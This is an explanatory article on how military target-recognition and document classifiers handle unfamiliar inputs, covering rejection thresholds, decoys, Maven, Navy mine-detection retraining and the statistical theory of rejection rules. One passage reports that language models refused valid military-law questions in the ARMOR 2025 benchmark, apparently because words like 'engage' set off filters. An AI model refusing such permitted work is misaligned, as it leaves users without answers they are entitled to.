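# How Military AI Classifiers Handle Unfamiliar Inputs

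## What it means for a classifier to reject an input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Armed forces use classifiers to label radar returns, infrared images, radio signals, sonar contacts and documents. When the input comes from a sensor and the categories are military objects, engineers call the software automatic target recognition (ATR). Developers train modern classifiers on examples already labeled with the correct category, known as training data. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels.

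A classifier rejects an input when it reports that none of its known labels fits well enough. An operator might see the word "unknown" on a screen. Ordinary classifiers have no such output and return a prediction for every input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes this as a drawback wherever a wrong prediction has serious consequences, and traces research on models that can withhold a prediction back to 1970.

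### From a radar image to a label

For example, developers might train a model on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of four vehicles: the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-70 troop carrier and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. SAR builds a picture of the ground from many radar echoes taken along a flight path. All four vehicles appear in MSTAR, a public collection of airborne radar images that has been the main benchmark for SAR vehicle recognition for more than 25 years, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026). MSTAR also contains the D7, a bulldozer. If the developers leave it out of training, it can serve as the unfamiliar fifth vehicle.

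The model receives a small image cut out around one vehicle. Its layers reduce the pixels to a shorter list of numbers, called features, that summarise the pattern of bright and dark returns. The last layer combines the features into one raw score for each of the four vehicle types. The model then converts the scores into percentages by raising a constant to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the percentages always add up to 100%. It labels the image with the vehicle type that has the largest percentage.

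Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image of a T-72 produces raw scores of 6 for the T-72, 2 for the BMP-2, 1 for the BTR-70 and 3 for the ZSU-23-4. Converting these scores to percentages gives the T-72 about 93%. An image of a bulldozer matches none of the four vehicles well and produces scores of 1, −3, −4 and −2, each 5 lower than before. The conversion depends only on the differences between scores, which have not changed, so the output is again "T-72, 93%". Scores for real images would rarely all drop by the same amount, but the conversion always ignores any drop that they share. The percentages compare the four vehicles with one another and do not measure whether the image resembles any of them.

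Engineers call such a model a closed-set classifier because it must give every input one of the labels from its training. The 93% means "93% if this is one of the four". *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) makes this condition explicit by distinguishing closed-set models, which return only the shares, from open-set models, which also return a separate score for whether the input belongs to any known class.

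### Adding an "unknown"

The simplest fix is to set a threshold and reject any input whose largest share falls below it. With a threshold of 80%, the system would still accept the bulldozer, whose largest share is 93%.

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, address the problem that deep networks are overconfident about vehicles absent from their training and can give similar outputs for familiar and unfamiliar vehicles. Two of the three work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their rule measures the overall size of the list of features, one step before the outputs. If the size is below a threshold, the system outputs "unknown", and if it is above, the system outputs the best-scoring vehicle. They also train the network to produce small feature values for some unlabeled "confusers", their term for vehicles outside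 the set of interest. The developers of the four-vehicle model could do the same with images of trucks and howitzers. They would then be relying on the bulldozer to fall below the threshold like the trucks, which the training encourages but does not ensure.

The part that rejects inputs can come before the classifier, come after it, or be built into it. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a filter in front of the classifier that compares each input with the training data and either passes it on or stops it. A developer can add such a filter to an existing classifier, but the filter has no information about where that classifier tends to err. A check placed after the classifier has that information, but it inherits any flaw in the classifier's confidence. Combining the classifier and the rejecting part in a single model lets them improve together in training, though it may mean designing a new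 algorithm.

Hendrickx and colleagues also separate two reasons for withholding a label. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot separate known classes, as when a blurred image fits a T-72 and a BMP-2 about equally. In novelty rejection, the input is too dissimilar to anything in the training data, as with the bulldozer. A sharper image might settle the choice between the T-72 and the BMP-2, but it would not let the model label the bulldozer correctly, because bulldozer is not one of its classes.

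### Where unfamiliar inputs come from

An input can differ from the training data because the object is new, the conditions are new, the sensor is faulty, or someone is deceiving it.

The bulldozer is a new object, and so is a drone whose radio signal matches nothing in a receiver's library. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines the recognition task as naming the known emitters and assigning all others to one extra class, "unknown". That class could contain both a hobbyist's drone and a new enemy type.

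A familiar object can look unfamiliar under new conditions. In MSTAR's standard test, models train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions that go up to 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, explains that even small changes of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. A T-72 seen from a steep angle may therefore produce an image unlike any T-72 in the training data.

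The right output for the steeply viewed tank differs from the right output for the bulldozer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs that leave the correct label the same from the arrival of a class absent from training. It argues that models should generalise across the first kind of change and reject new classes. The tank should therefore be labelled "T-72", with "unknown" as second best. Two research fields have developed around this difference. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from classes absent from training. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging any input that does not come from the kind of data used in training, so such a detector may flag both the tank and the bulldozer.

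A faulty sensor corrupts the data even when the object is ordinary. If the cooling fails in a drone's infrared camera, noise obscures the image, and a classifier that cannot reject inputs will still identify vehicles in it. A classifier that can reject inputs can return "unknown" instead, which is most useful to a maintenance crew.

An enemy can deceive a classifier by disguising a real T-72 with camouflage netting or jamming, or by deploying an inflatable decoy that looks like one. Rejection rules flag inputs that look unfamiliar, so they may catch the netted tank but are much less likely to catch a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar. Small, calculated changes to an input, known as adversarial attacks, can also push a learned classifier to a wrong label. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that the maturing of these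 techniques changes what human control over an autonomous weapon has to involve.

War produces many unfamiliar inputs. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, stresses that autonomous systems need field data that aligns with the data used to develop and test them, and that conflict is harsh, changing and adversarial. Images of enemy equipment are scarce. Flynn and colleagues point out that each added target, viewing angle and operating condition multiplies the cost of measuring real radar data, and no army can freely collect radar images of an adversary's newest tank. Developers fill the gap with images simulated from 3D models, but *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) cautions that vehicles in the field may differ significantly from those models. Crews add armour, fuel drums and cages over turrets, for example.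 The surroundings can also change. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset, reports that most earlier radar collections come from open ground such as grassland, and a model trained on them may then have to work among factory buildings.

### Two errors and what they cost

A false acceptance is an unfamiliar input that receives a known label, such as a bulldozer labeled a T-72. A false rejection is a familiar input that the system marks unknown, such as an ordinary T-72 seen from an ordinary angle. These definitions work well for new objects but less well for new conditions. A T-72 seen from an unfamiliar, steep angle and labeled "T-72" counts as a false acceptance, even though the label is correct. Technical papers may also differ in which result they call positive. Flynn and colleagues treat flagging a confuser as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a false rejection.

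For a given scoring method, raising the threshold means that the classifier labels fewer bulldozers as tanks but rejects more real tanks. Where to set the threshold depends on how the label will be used.

If a munition searches an area and attacks T-72s on its own, a false acceptance can kill the driver of a bulldozer. A false rejection lets a tank go, which may be only a missed opportunity or may lead to the deaths of troops the tank was about to fire on. False rejections matter more for a ship's gun that defends against incoming missiles, because failing to identify a real missile can lose the ship, and the gun has only seconds to respond.

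Errors have different consequences for a radar warning receiver, which detects radar signals striking an aircraft and shows the crew their likely source. If it matches a new missile radar to an old air-traffic radar, the crew flies on unaware of the threat. If it matches the signal to the wrong missile system, the crew may choose countermeasures that don't work. A false rejection is less serious here because "unknown radar" still alerts the crew, although they can't tailor their response to the specific radar.

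In a document queue, where software sorts reports by subject and sends them to analysts, false rejection takes up somebody's time. False acceptance takes up less time per item and is harder to notice. For example, the software could file a report about a new kind of weapon under "routine maintenance", and no analyst who would recognise its importance would open it.

Choosing a threshold is harder in all of these systems because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a system handles 1,000 contacts, 10 of them unfamiliar, and wrongly rejects 5% of the familiar ones. It will mark about 50 familiar objects "unknown", along with at most 10 unfamiliar ones.

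### What rejection is not

A missed detection happens before the classifier assigns any label. Zhou and colleagues describe the classical radar chain, which Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993. A pre-screening stage scans a large scene and discards regions that obviously hold no target, and a discrimination stage then removes natural clutter from what remains. The classifier receives an image only after both stages. If pre-screening discards the patch of ground where the bulldozer stands, the classifier never gets an input to reject. The operator then sees a blank display instead of an "unknown" label, which would have indicated that something was there.

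Rejection also does not reliably catch confident errors on familiar classes. The four-vehicle model may label a BMP-2 as a T-72 with 97% confidence, even though it was trained on hundreds of BMP-2 images. The input may be ordinary, and its feature values may be as large as those for a correct answer, so a rejection rule will catch the error only if some score happens to drop. The remedy is better training on the known classes. A test that measures only how well a system detects unknowns will miss these errors.

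Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also abstain or refuse, and both can look like rejection. A model abstains when it says that it does not know or cannot tell, which is the closest equivalent to "unknown". It refuses when its rules forbid the task, even if it could have answered correctly. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, a set of multiple-choice questions on US military law and ethics, found that models declined valid questions about doctrine, apparently because words such as "engage" set off filters against violence. Those questions were not unfamiliar in the way the bulldozer is. The benchmark also counts any answer that does not match one of the three options as a refusal, so it would score "I cannot tell" the same as "I am not allowed to help".

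### What happens after "unknown"

A rejection changes nothing by itself. Its effect comes through the default action, meaning whatever the larger system does next.

One default is to hold, which means the weapon does not fire, or the software attaches no label and waits for another image. Holding works well for the munition over the bulldozer, because a parked vehicle will often still be there on the next pass, when the munition may have a better angle. It works badly for the ship's gun, because the ship will be hit if the gun does nothing for five seconds.

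Another option is to ask a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the usual civilian rationale, taken from medicine, that the machine handles the easy cases and frees human experts for the hard ones. Shaya proposes a version for radar that doesn't need a better network. The system already has the angle from which it took the image, so it can compute how far that angle is from the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This would catch the steeply viewed T-72 but not the bulldozer seen from a well-covered angle, because the rule checks only the candidate vehicles and the bulldozer isn't one of them. Asking a person also requires a working radio link, enough time, and an analyst who has more information than the same smeared image.

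The remaining option is to keep processing the object without a label. A tracker can follow an object it cannot identify, which loses little and leaves time for a second look. Continuing is more dangerous when the next program in the chain has no field for "unknown" and substitutes the highest-scoring label, because the operator then sees the bulldozer labeled as a T-72, and the rejection appears only in a log file. Rules further down the chain can do similar damage if they treat every unidentified object inside a certain zone as hostile. In that case, the classifier has worked as its designers intended, but the error that a false acceptance would have caused still happens.

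## Where defence contractors use classifiers, and what they disclose

Contractors seldom describe publicly the design choices that determine whether a military classifier can output "unknown". They publish press releases, customer stories and catalogue entries, and governments publish contract notices and programme documents. These documents are decent evidence of whether a system exists, who built it and what it should be able to name, but weak evidence of how well it works, because companies write theirs to win customers and choose which numbers to publish.

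### Ten projects from an audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's AI work, on 14 October 2026. It covers ten of the 378 projects that parts of the department had reported by February. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO chose one project from each of ten organisations, so the ten are not a representative sample.

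Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, summarised seven of them:

| Organisation | Project | What the software has to name |
|---|---|---|
| Army | AI sensors for the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle | Enemy drones |
| Navy, with partners | Target recognition on uncrewed craft | Targets at sea, types not given |
| Intelligence agencies | Search of satellite images and video | Military objects |
| Space Force | Watching objects in orbit | Disguised weapons among ordinary debris |
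| Special Operations Command | CHAOS, which lets air and sea drones from different makers work together | Mainly coordination |
| Cyber Command, with Johns Hopkins University | AI agents that merge data behind a language model | No fixed list |
| Marine Corps | AI agents that advise small units cut off from their commanders | No fixed list |

A picture caption in Eisner's (2026) NPR report, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, also mentions counter-camouflage, which may or may not belong to one of these seven.

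The Space Force has perhaps the hardest recognition problem on the list, because the object it most wants to find is one that an enemy has built to look like junk. A rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs would tend to accept a well-disguised weapon as junk, just as it would accept a good inflatable tank as a real one.

### Images from drones, satellites and vehicles

Project Maven is the best documented of the image systems. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it now also uses satellite photographs, radar images and other feeds. GAO describes software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and directs analysts to abnormal activity in near real time. Abnormal activity differs from an unfamiliar input. For example, a column of ordinary trucks in an odd place is abnormal, but a classifier may be able to identify every truck in it.

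Google worked on Maven's early software and let its contract lapse after staff protests. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, now supplies the Maven Smart System, where most users see the results. By March 2026, at least 32 companies were involved in Maven and nearly 25,000 US personnel used it. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, with a lasting place in the budget, by September. In an October announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026), the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office listed the system among the programmes it supports.

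On the Maven screen, yellow outlines mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. Published descriptions of the screen do not mention a marking for an object that the software detected but could not name, though the system may well have one. If it does not, an unfamiliar vehicle would get either a yellow outline or no outline, and in the second case the operator would see no more marking than on an empty field.

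The most recent public accuracy figure dates from 2024. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, against 84% for human analysts. The 60% figure does not separate types of error. Depending on how the corps counted, the errors could include tanks labelled as trucks, tanks that the software missed and farm machinery labelled as tanks, of which only the last would be a false acceptance.

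The XM30, the Army's planned replacement for the Bradley, is at a much earlier stage. It has its own entry in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. In 2023 the Army chose General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall to design competing versions. *Argumenty i Fakty* describes planned sensors that would detect and track enemy drones in real time so that soldiers can react sooner, but it doesn't name a supplier.

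Drones fit badly into a fixed list of labels because their builders change the airframe, motors and payload every few months. The crew of an XM30 may not need the exact model, though, since "drone" or "not a drone" could be enough to start tracking. The difficulty is then telling an enemy drone from a friendly one, which may be the same commercial product.

### Radar signals

Radar warning receivers traditionally identify signals using a library. The receiver measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and the gaps between pulses, then looks for an entry with similar values. If nothing comes close, it reports the signal as unknown, so the lookup itself rejects unfamiliar inputs. But modern radars change frequency and pulse pattern in software, so a known radar in a new mode may match nothing or match the wrong entry.

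Machine learning can help here, because a trained model may pick up patterns that stay the same when the mode changes. But if engineers replace the library with a closed-set classifier, they lose the built-in "unknown" result and have to add one back.

RTX, the US company that owns Raytheon, announced in February 2025 that it had flight-tested what it called the first radar warning receiver with machine learning for fourth-generation fighters, such as the F-16. The company presented the software as an addition to receivers already in service, which suggests but does not establish that the receivers' old library remains available as a fallback.

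In 2023, Germany chose the Swedish company Saab to supply the sensor suite for an electronic-warfare version of the Eurofighter, with AI software from the German defence start-up Helsing. Airbus, which builds the German aircraft, gave 2030 as the target for NATO certification, so the project is still in development in 2026. Neither RTX nor Helsing appears to have published how often its software misidentifies an unfamiliar radar as a known one.

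### Mines and the AMMO project

Argumenty i Fakty does not identify the Navy's uncrewed craft or their targets. Its description would fit the Navy's work on mines, the area where suppliers have disclosed the most.

An uncrewed underwater vehicle sweeps the seabed with sonar and builds images from the echoes. A mine often appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, but so do some rocks, oil drums and lobster pots. Alex Campbell is the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In a customer story by Latent AI, one of the suppliers, he said that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii and that the enemy keeps changing tactics. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a contract notice for small businesses, calls for adaptive algorithms on the same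 premise, that recognition performance is degraded.

DIU and the Navy set up Project AMMO to shorten the time between noticing such a problem and fixing it. According to ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, five companies received prototype agreements in the autumn of 2022: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. DIU later issued "success memos" and said that all five would move into production. The companies sell tools for tracking, changing and redeploying recognition models, which is a different business from designing the models.

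Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97% reduction in model update time, from six months to a few days, shown at a Navy exercise in the autumn of 2023. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* and Elsins, who runs Domino's public-sector sales, make the same claim. A 97% reduction from six months leaves five or six days, which is consistent with the reported figure.

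Another account from the same supplier, Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, reports that deployment to the vehicles fell from six months to two weeks and retraining from 12 months to two weeks. Two weeks is more than twice the five or six days given above, though the two sets of figures may cover different parts of the process or different trials. All of the figures come from the sellers or the offices that sponsored the work, and a shorter update time does not show whether the updated model finds more mines.

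DIU's product catalogue entry *Arize Ai — AMMO* is the closest thing to a public description of how AMMO treats unfamiliar inputs. Arize's tool lets developers plot and cluster data so that they can identify new targets faster. Clustering generally groups images for which a model computes similar lists of features. Images of a new type of mine may form their own cluster, away from those for known mines and known rocks, and a developer can open a few to inspect them.

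That helps a developer on shore after the mission. The suppliers' main claims do not cover vehicles that withhold a label while still over the object.

### From a rejected image to a new model

In the usual cycle, the classifier rejects an unfamiliar input, such as a vehicle's sensor reading of a mine with a new shape. The crew collects the input, an analyst labels it, developers retrain the model, and the new version goes back to the field.

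When the classifier finds no good match for a sonar image, the vehicle marks the image "unknown" and stores it on its own drive. At this point only the Navy holds the data. Because developers retrain the classifier on the images it rejects, they can miss errors in the images it accepts. If it labels a new type of mine "rock", nobody has a reason to open the image, and the next model will probably repeat the mistake. Developers can catch some of these errors by asking analysts to check a random sample of accepted images too.

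Monitoring tools like those Arize and Fiddler sell offer a partial safeguard. They typically compare a batch of recent inputs or scores with those from training. A shift is a sign that conditions have changed, even when every image received a confident label, but developers cannot tell from it which images were mislabelled.

Data collection is slow under water because radio barely travels through the sea, so crews generally copy the data after recovering the vehicle. An aircraft can transmit images during the flight, but a weak link may carry only small clips, and developers never get the data the aircraft discards. In AMMO, the Navy's images then move to rented computers owned by a contractor, where they stay for the rest of the process. AWS's *Unlocking the future of underwater defense* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs on GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud set aside for US government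 work.

To label an object, a person must be able to find out what it was. For a mine, this might mean sending down a diver or a camera. For an enemy's submarines, it means gathering many images of different boats and labelling each one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gave this as an example of why usable training data are hard to get.

Labelling also gives more companies access to the data. In November 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, gave Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract for Maven worth up to $708 million over seven years. The Pentagon's contract for the Maven Smart System itself had a ceiling of $1.3 billion. A retraining time of "a few days" would mean much less if it were measured only from the end of labelling.

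If the developers have hundreds of images of the mine, they can add it as a class of its own, but with only a dozen they may do better to put it among the objects that the model should learn to reject. They also have to keep the old images in the training set, because a network trained only on new data tends to lose what it learned before. Retraining also changes the model's scores, so the developers must set the rejection threshold again. A threshold that rejected 5% of familiar objects before retraining may reject 2% or 15% afterwards.

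The contract determines who may use the data at this stage. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its vendor contracts do not give it the rights. With Maven, Palantir kept ownership of its platform, while the government owns the logic that the project's staff set up on it.

The last step is to fit the model onto the vehicle's small computer. Engineers compress the model to do this, often by storing its numbers less precisely. DIU's requirements include this hardware-specific preparation, and Latent AI's product does it. Compression can shift the scores slightly, so a threshold that developers checked only on the full-size model may work differently at sea. An enemy that recovers a vehicle from the water also gets the classifier, and possibly the threshold.

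A fast update cycle shortens how long a classifier keeps making the same mistake. In ten months of deployment in Europe, Maven's developers and suppliers made 62 changes to the system, about one every five days. Even a fast cycle doesn't help the first time a vehicle encounters a new object, when the vehicle has only its rejection rule to rely on.

### Documents and language models

In security work, "classification" means deciding how secret information is, so software that assigns secrecy levels is a classifier in both the security and the AI sense. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of such software. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a memo from Feinberg calls for a small-scale deployment to start within six months. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI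 tools that the Air Force developed.

In an August notice, the Air Force asked industry for ideas to replace the manual process, in which hundreds of officials work with outdated programs and often classify documents at too high a level. The notice listed a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the trial would use.

How ACME should treat unfamiliar inputs depends on whether it makes original classification decisions or applies existing ones. An original decision is the first ruling on a piece of information, and under the rules only designated officials may make one. Staff who later write about the same subject apply that ruling. Software that matches new documents to existing rulings works as an ordinary classifier, and it could send any document that has no match to an official. Software that made original decisions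 would, by definition, be handling unfamiliar inputs, since no ruling would exist yet.

According to Feinberg's memo, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original decisions if the trial succeeds. This might be only a searchable record of what officials decided. Lawrence notes, however, that people have historically been responsible for these decisions, and it isn't clear how much of that responsibility the software will take over.

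Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that marking information too low can expose a plan to an adversary, while marking it too high can keep it from allies who need it. A cautious default would hold unmatched documents at the higher level until an official reads them. This would protect secrets but add to the over-classification that the trial is meant to reduce. Wallin also thought most of the information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

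A rejection rule does not address Wallin's other worry, that an adversary can piece together a secret from many harmless documents. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system combines maintenance, supply and deployment records into a list of the units most likely to be unready. Each record is properly labelled and looks familiar. The sensitive item is the resulting list, and a classifier that only checks incoming documents one at a time would not check that list.

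Commercial language models reach far more military users than ACME will. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil website in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece, reports that xAI's Grok and a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT were added later. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes an official who put the number of users at 80,000 that December and 1.5 million in June 2026. War on the Rocks reports that the number of approved suppliers of advanced models for the department's most secret networks rose from one to eight on 1 May.

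Most people use these models to draft and summarise, but a model also works as a classifier whenever someone asks it to sort reports by subject or fill in a form with fixed choices. According to MeriTalk, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team had built a tool that cut the time for one type of incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. If the form for such a report has no "unknown" option, the model has the same problem as the four-vehicle classifier with the bulldozer. If there is one, whether the model picks it depends on the wording of the instructions and how the supplier trained the model, and an officer may have no threshold to adjust.

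How a system handles unfamiliar inputs can change when its model supplier does. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. The Pentagon had meanwhile fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the model's use and ordered the armed forces to phase it out. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that Maven used models from xAI and OpenAI, among others. Such a swap could make Maven more or less likely to flag a report as unfamiliar, even if all its image classifiers stayed the same.

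### What contractors keep to themselves

None of Palantir, RTX, Helsing or the AMMO suppliers appears to have published a rejection threshold, a false-acceptance rate or a test set for a system in military use. Official documents provide little of this information and can be confusing. In 2022, Pentagon research officials told GAO that the department had no deep neural networks in use, although analysts had worked with Maven's image recognition since 2017, and image recognition nearly always relies on such networks.

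Secrecy partly explains why contractors disclose so little. A false-acceptance rate for each type of object would show an enemy which vehicles to imitate, and the list of labels alone can reveal what a country's intelligence services have recorded, especially for radar signals. The test images may also be secret, and if the government owns them, the contractor has no right to release them. Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the threshold, because a cut-off of 0.8 means very little to someone without the model that produces the scores.

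Companies also have commercial reasons for disclosing little. A false-acceptance rate depends heavily on which unfamiliar objects the tester chose, so a firm that tests a tank recogniser against similar-looking armoured vehicles will report a higher rate than a rival that tests against buses. Publishing the test set would let buyers see the difference, but competitors could then train on it, and the test would measure very little.

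Neither reason prevents a company from testing its rejection method on a public dataset such as MSTAR and publishing the result. Researchers at the Air Force's own laboratory, including Flynn and colleagues, publish work on rejecting unfamiliar vehicles. A contractor's result on old public images would not reveal how its fielded system performs, but it would at least show that the method can output "unknown". The contractors instead publish update times, which give an enemy nothing to exploit.

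## What theory says a rejection rule can guarantee

Even if a contractor published its rejection threshold, a cut-off such as 0.8 would keep errors below a known level only under certain assumptions about the inputs. Statisticians have proved that certain rules are the best possible for familiar inputs, but many of the proofs about unfamiliar inputs establish limits on what any rule can achieve.

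### Chow's rule

The oldest result comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision and gave a weight to each kind of error, rejection and correct reading. The version in common use, which dates from 1970, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label, d to a rejection and 0 to a correct label.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d. If an input's most likely class has probability p, accepting that class has an expected loss of 1 − p. Accepting is therefore at least as good as rejecting when 1 − p ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d. The loss on one input does not affect the loss on another, so a classifier that chooses the option with the lower expected loss for every input also has the lowest possible average loss.

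Suppose the operators think five rejections are as bad as one wrong label. Then d, the penalty for a rejection when a wrong label counts as 1, is 0.2, and the machine should accept its most probable label if that label's probability is at least 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need the exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If a wrong label could kill a bulldozer driver and a rejection requires only a second pass, d might be 0.01 and the threshold 99%. With four classes, the highest probability is never below 25%, so a machine with d above 0.75 would never reject anything.

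The machine mislabels one in five inputs right at the 80% threshold. So if the operators tighten the threshold slightly and the machine rejects 100 more inputs, it avoids about 20 errors and gives up about 80 correct labels.

All of this assumes that p is the true probability. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that p is difficult to estimate, especially with deep networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, a model that is overconfident about BMP-2s could have a higher threshold for that label alone.

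### Why the rule fails on unfamiliar inputs

Separate thresholds do not help with the bulldozer. Suppose the four-vehicle classifier gives an image raw scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score gives 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 57.6. The first class therefore gets 54.6 out of 57.6, or 95%, however weak the match, because the percentages only compare the four classes with one another.

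If d is 0.1, the machine accepts the label with an estimated error rate of about 5%, but the label is always wrong for a bulldozer because it belongs to none of the known classes. Chow's rule therefore works for ambiguity rejection, where the doubt is between known classes, but not for novelty rejection.

In theory, the rule can account for an unfamiliar object by including u, the probability that it belongs to no known class. The label is then correct with probability (1 − u) × p, and the machine should accept it only if that product is at least 1 − d. With p at 95% and d at 0.1, u must be below about 5%.

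The difficulty is finding u. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rule combines the ordinary risk of error with a likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability among unfamiliar objects divided by its probability among familiar ones. When there are no unfamiliar objects, the rule becomes Chow's. The acceptable ratio also depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. If they make up 2% of inputs, the machine in this example can accept an image that is up to 2.6 times as probable among unfamiliar objects as among familiar ones. If they make up 30%, the image has to be at least about eight times as probable among familiar objects.

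A rejection rule that ignores the ratio, as Chow's rule does, can perform very badly. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs one case in which Chow's rule accepts every input the best rule would reject, and another in which it rejects every input the best rule would accept. But a developer can't calculate the ratio without knowing what the unfamiliar objects look like, so researchers have designed scores that are meant to replace it and use only familiar data.

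### Scores based on the classifier's outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest candidate, the highest softmax probability. Softmax converts raw scores to percentages, and this score is the largest percentage. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but a real digit still outscored a noise image about 90% of the time. The percentage was useless as a measure of confidence but fairly useful for ranking inputs. It could not rank the T-72 and the bulldozer in the first section, because both were labelled "T-72, 93%".

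The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the overall level of the raw scores that the percentages discard. The formula is:

E(x) = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s_K)

Here s₁ to s_K are the raw scores for the K known classes, and a lower energy means a more familiar input. The T-72's raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 3 give an energy of −6.07. The bulldozer's scores of 1, −3, −4 and −2 give −1.07. A threshold of −4 would accept the tank and reject the bulldozer.

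That result depends on the bulldozer getting low raw scores, which ordinary training does not require. Training penalises a model based on the percentages, which stay the same if all the raw scores rise or fall by the same amount. In practice, unfamiliar objects often get lower raw scores, and the extra training on "confusers" that Flynn and colleagues use is one way to encourage this.

### Open-space risk and distance scores

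Neither of these scores sets an outer limit on a class. An image with exaggerated versions of the features that separate T-72s from the other three vehicles may get a higher T-72 score than any real T-72. In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues described this problem as open-space risk, the share of a known class's assigned space that lies far from every training example of that class.

Suppose a classifier uses one feature that runs from 0 to 100, and every T-72 in training falls between 60 and 70. Two rules would both label all of these tanks correctly. The first labels everything above 55 as a T-72. It covers 45 units, 35 of which contain no training example, so its open-space risk is 78%. The second labels only values from 55 to 75 as a T-72. It covers 20 units, 10 of them empty, so its risk is 50%.

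Distance scores draw such limits. The most common one uses the Mahalanobis distance. Developers run the training images through the finished network and record the feature list z for each image. They average the lists within each class to get a centre, μ_c, and calculate a matrix Σ that records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the score for a new image as:

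s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The system measures the squared distance to every class centre, keeps the smallest, and negates it so that a higher score means a more familiar image. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences along features that vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10, an image 3 units from the centre along the first has a squared distance of 9, while an image 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 0.09.

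OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, adds an "unknown" class to a trained network. For each known class, developers take the training images that the network labelled correctly and measure how far each image's raw scores lie from the class average. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. The curve estimates how unusual a given distance would be for a real member of the class.

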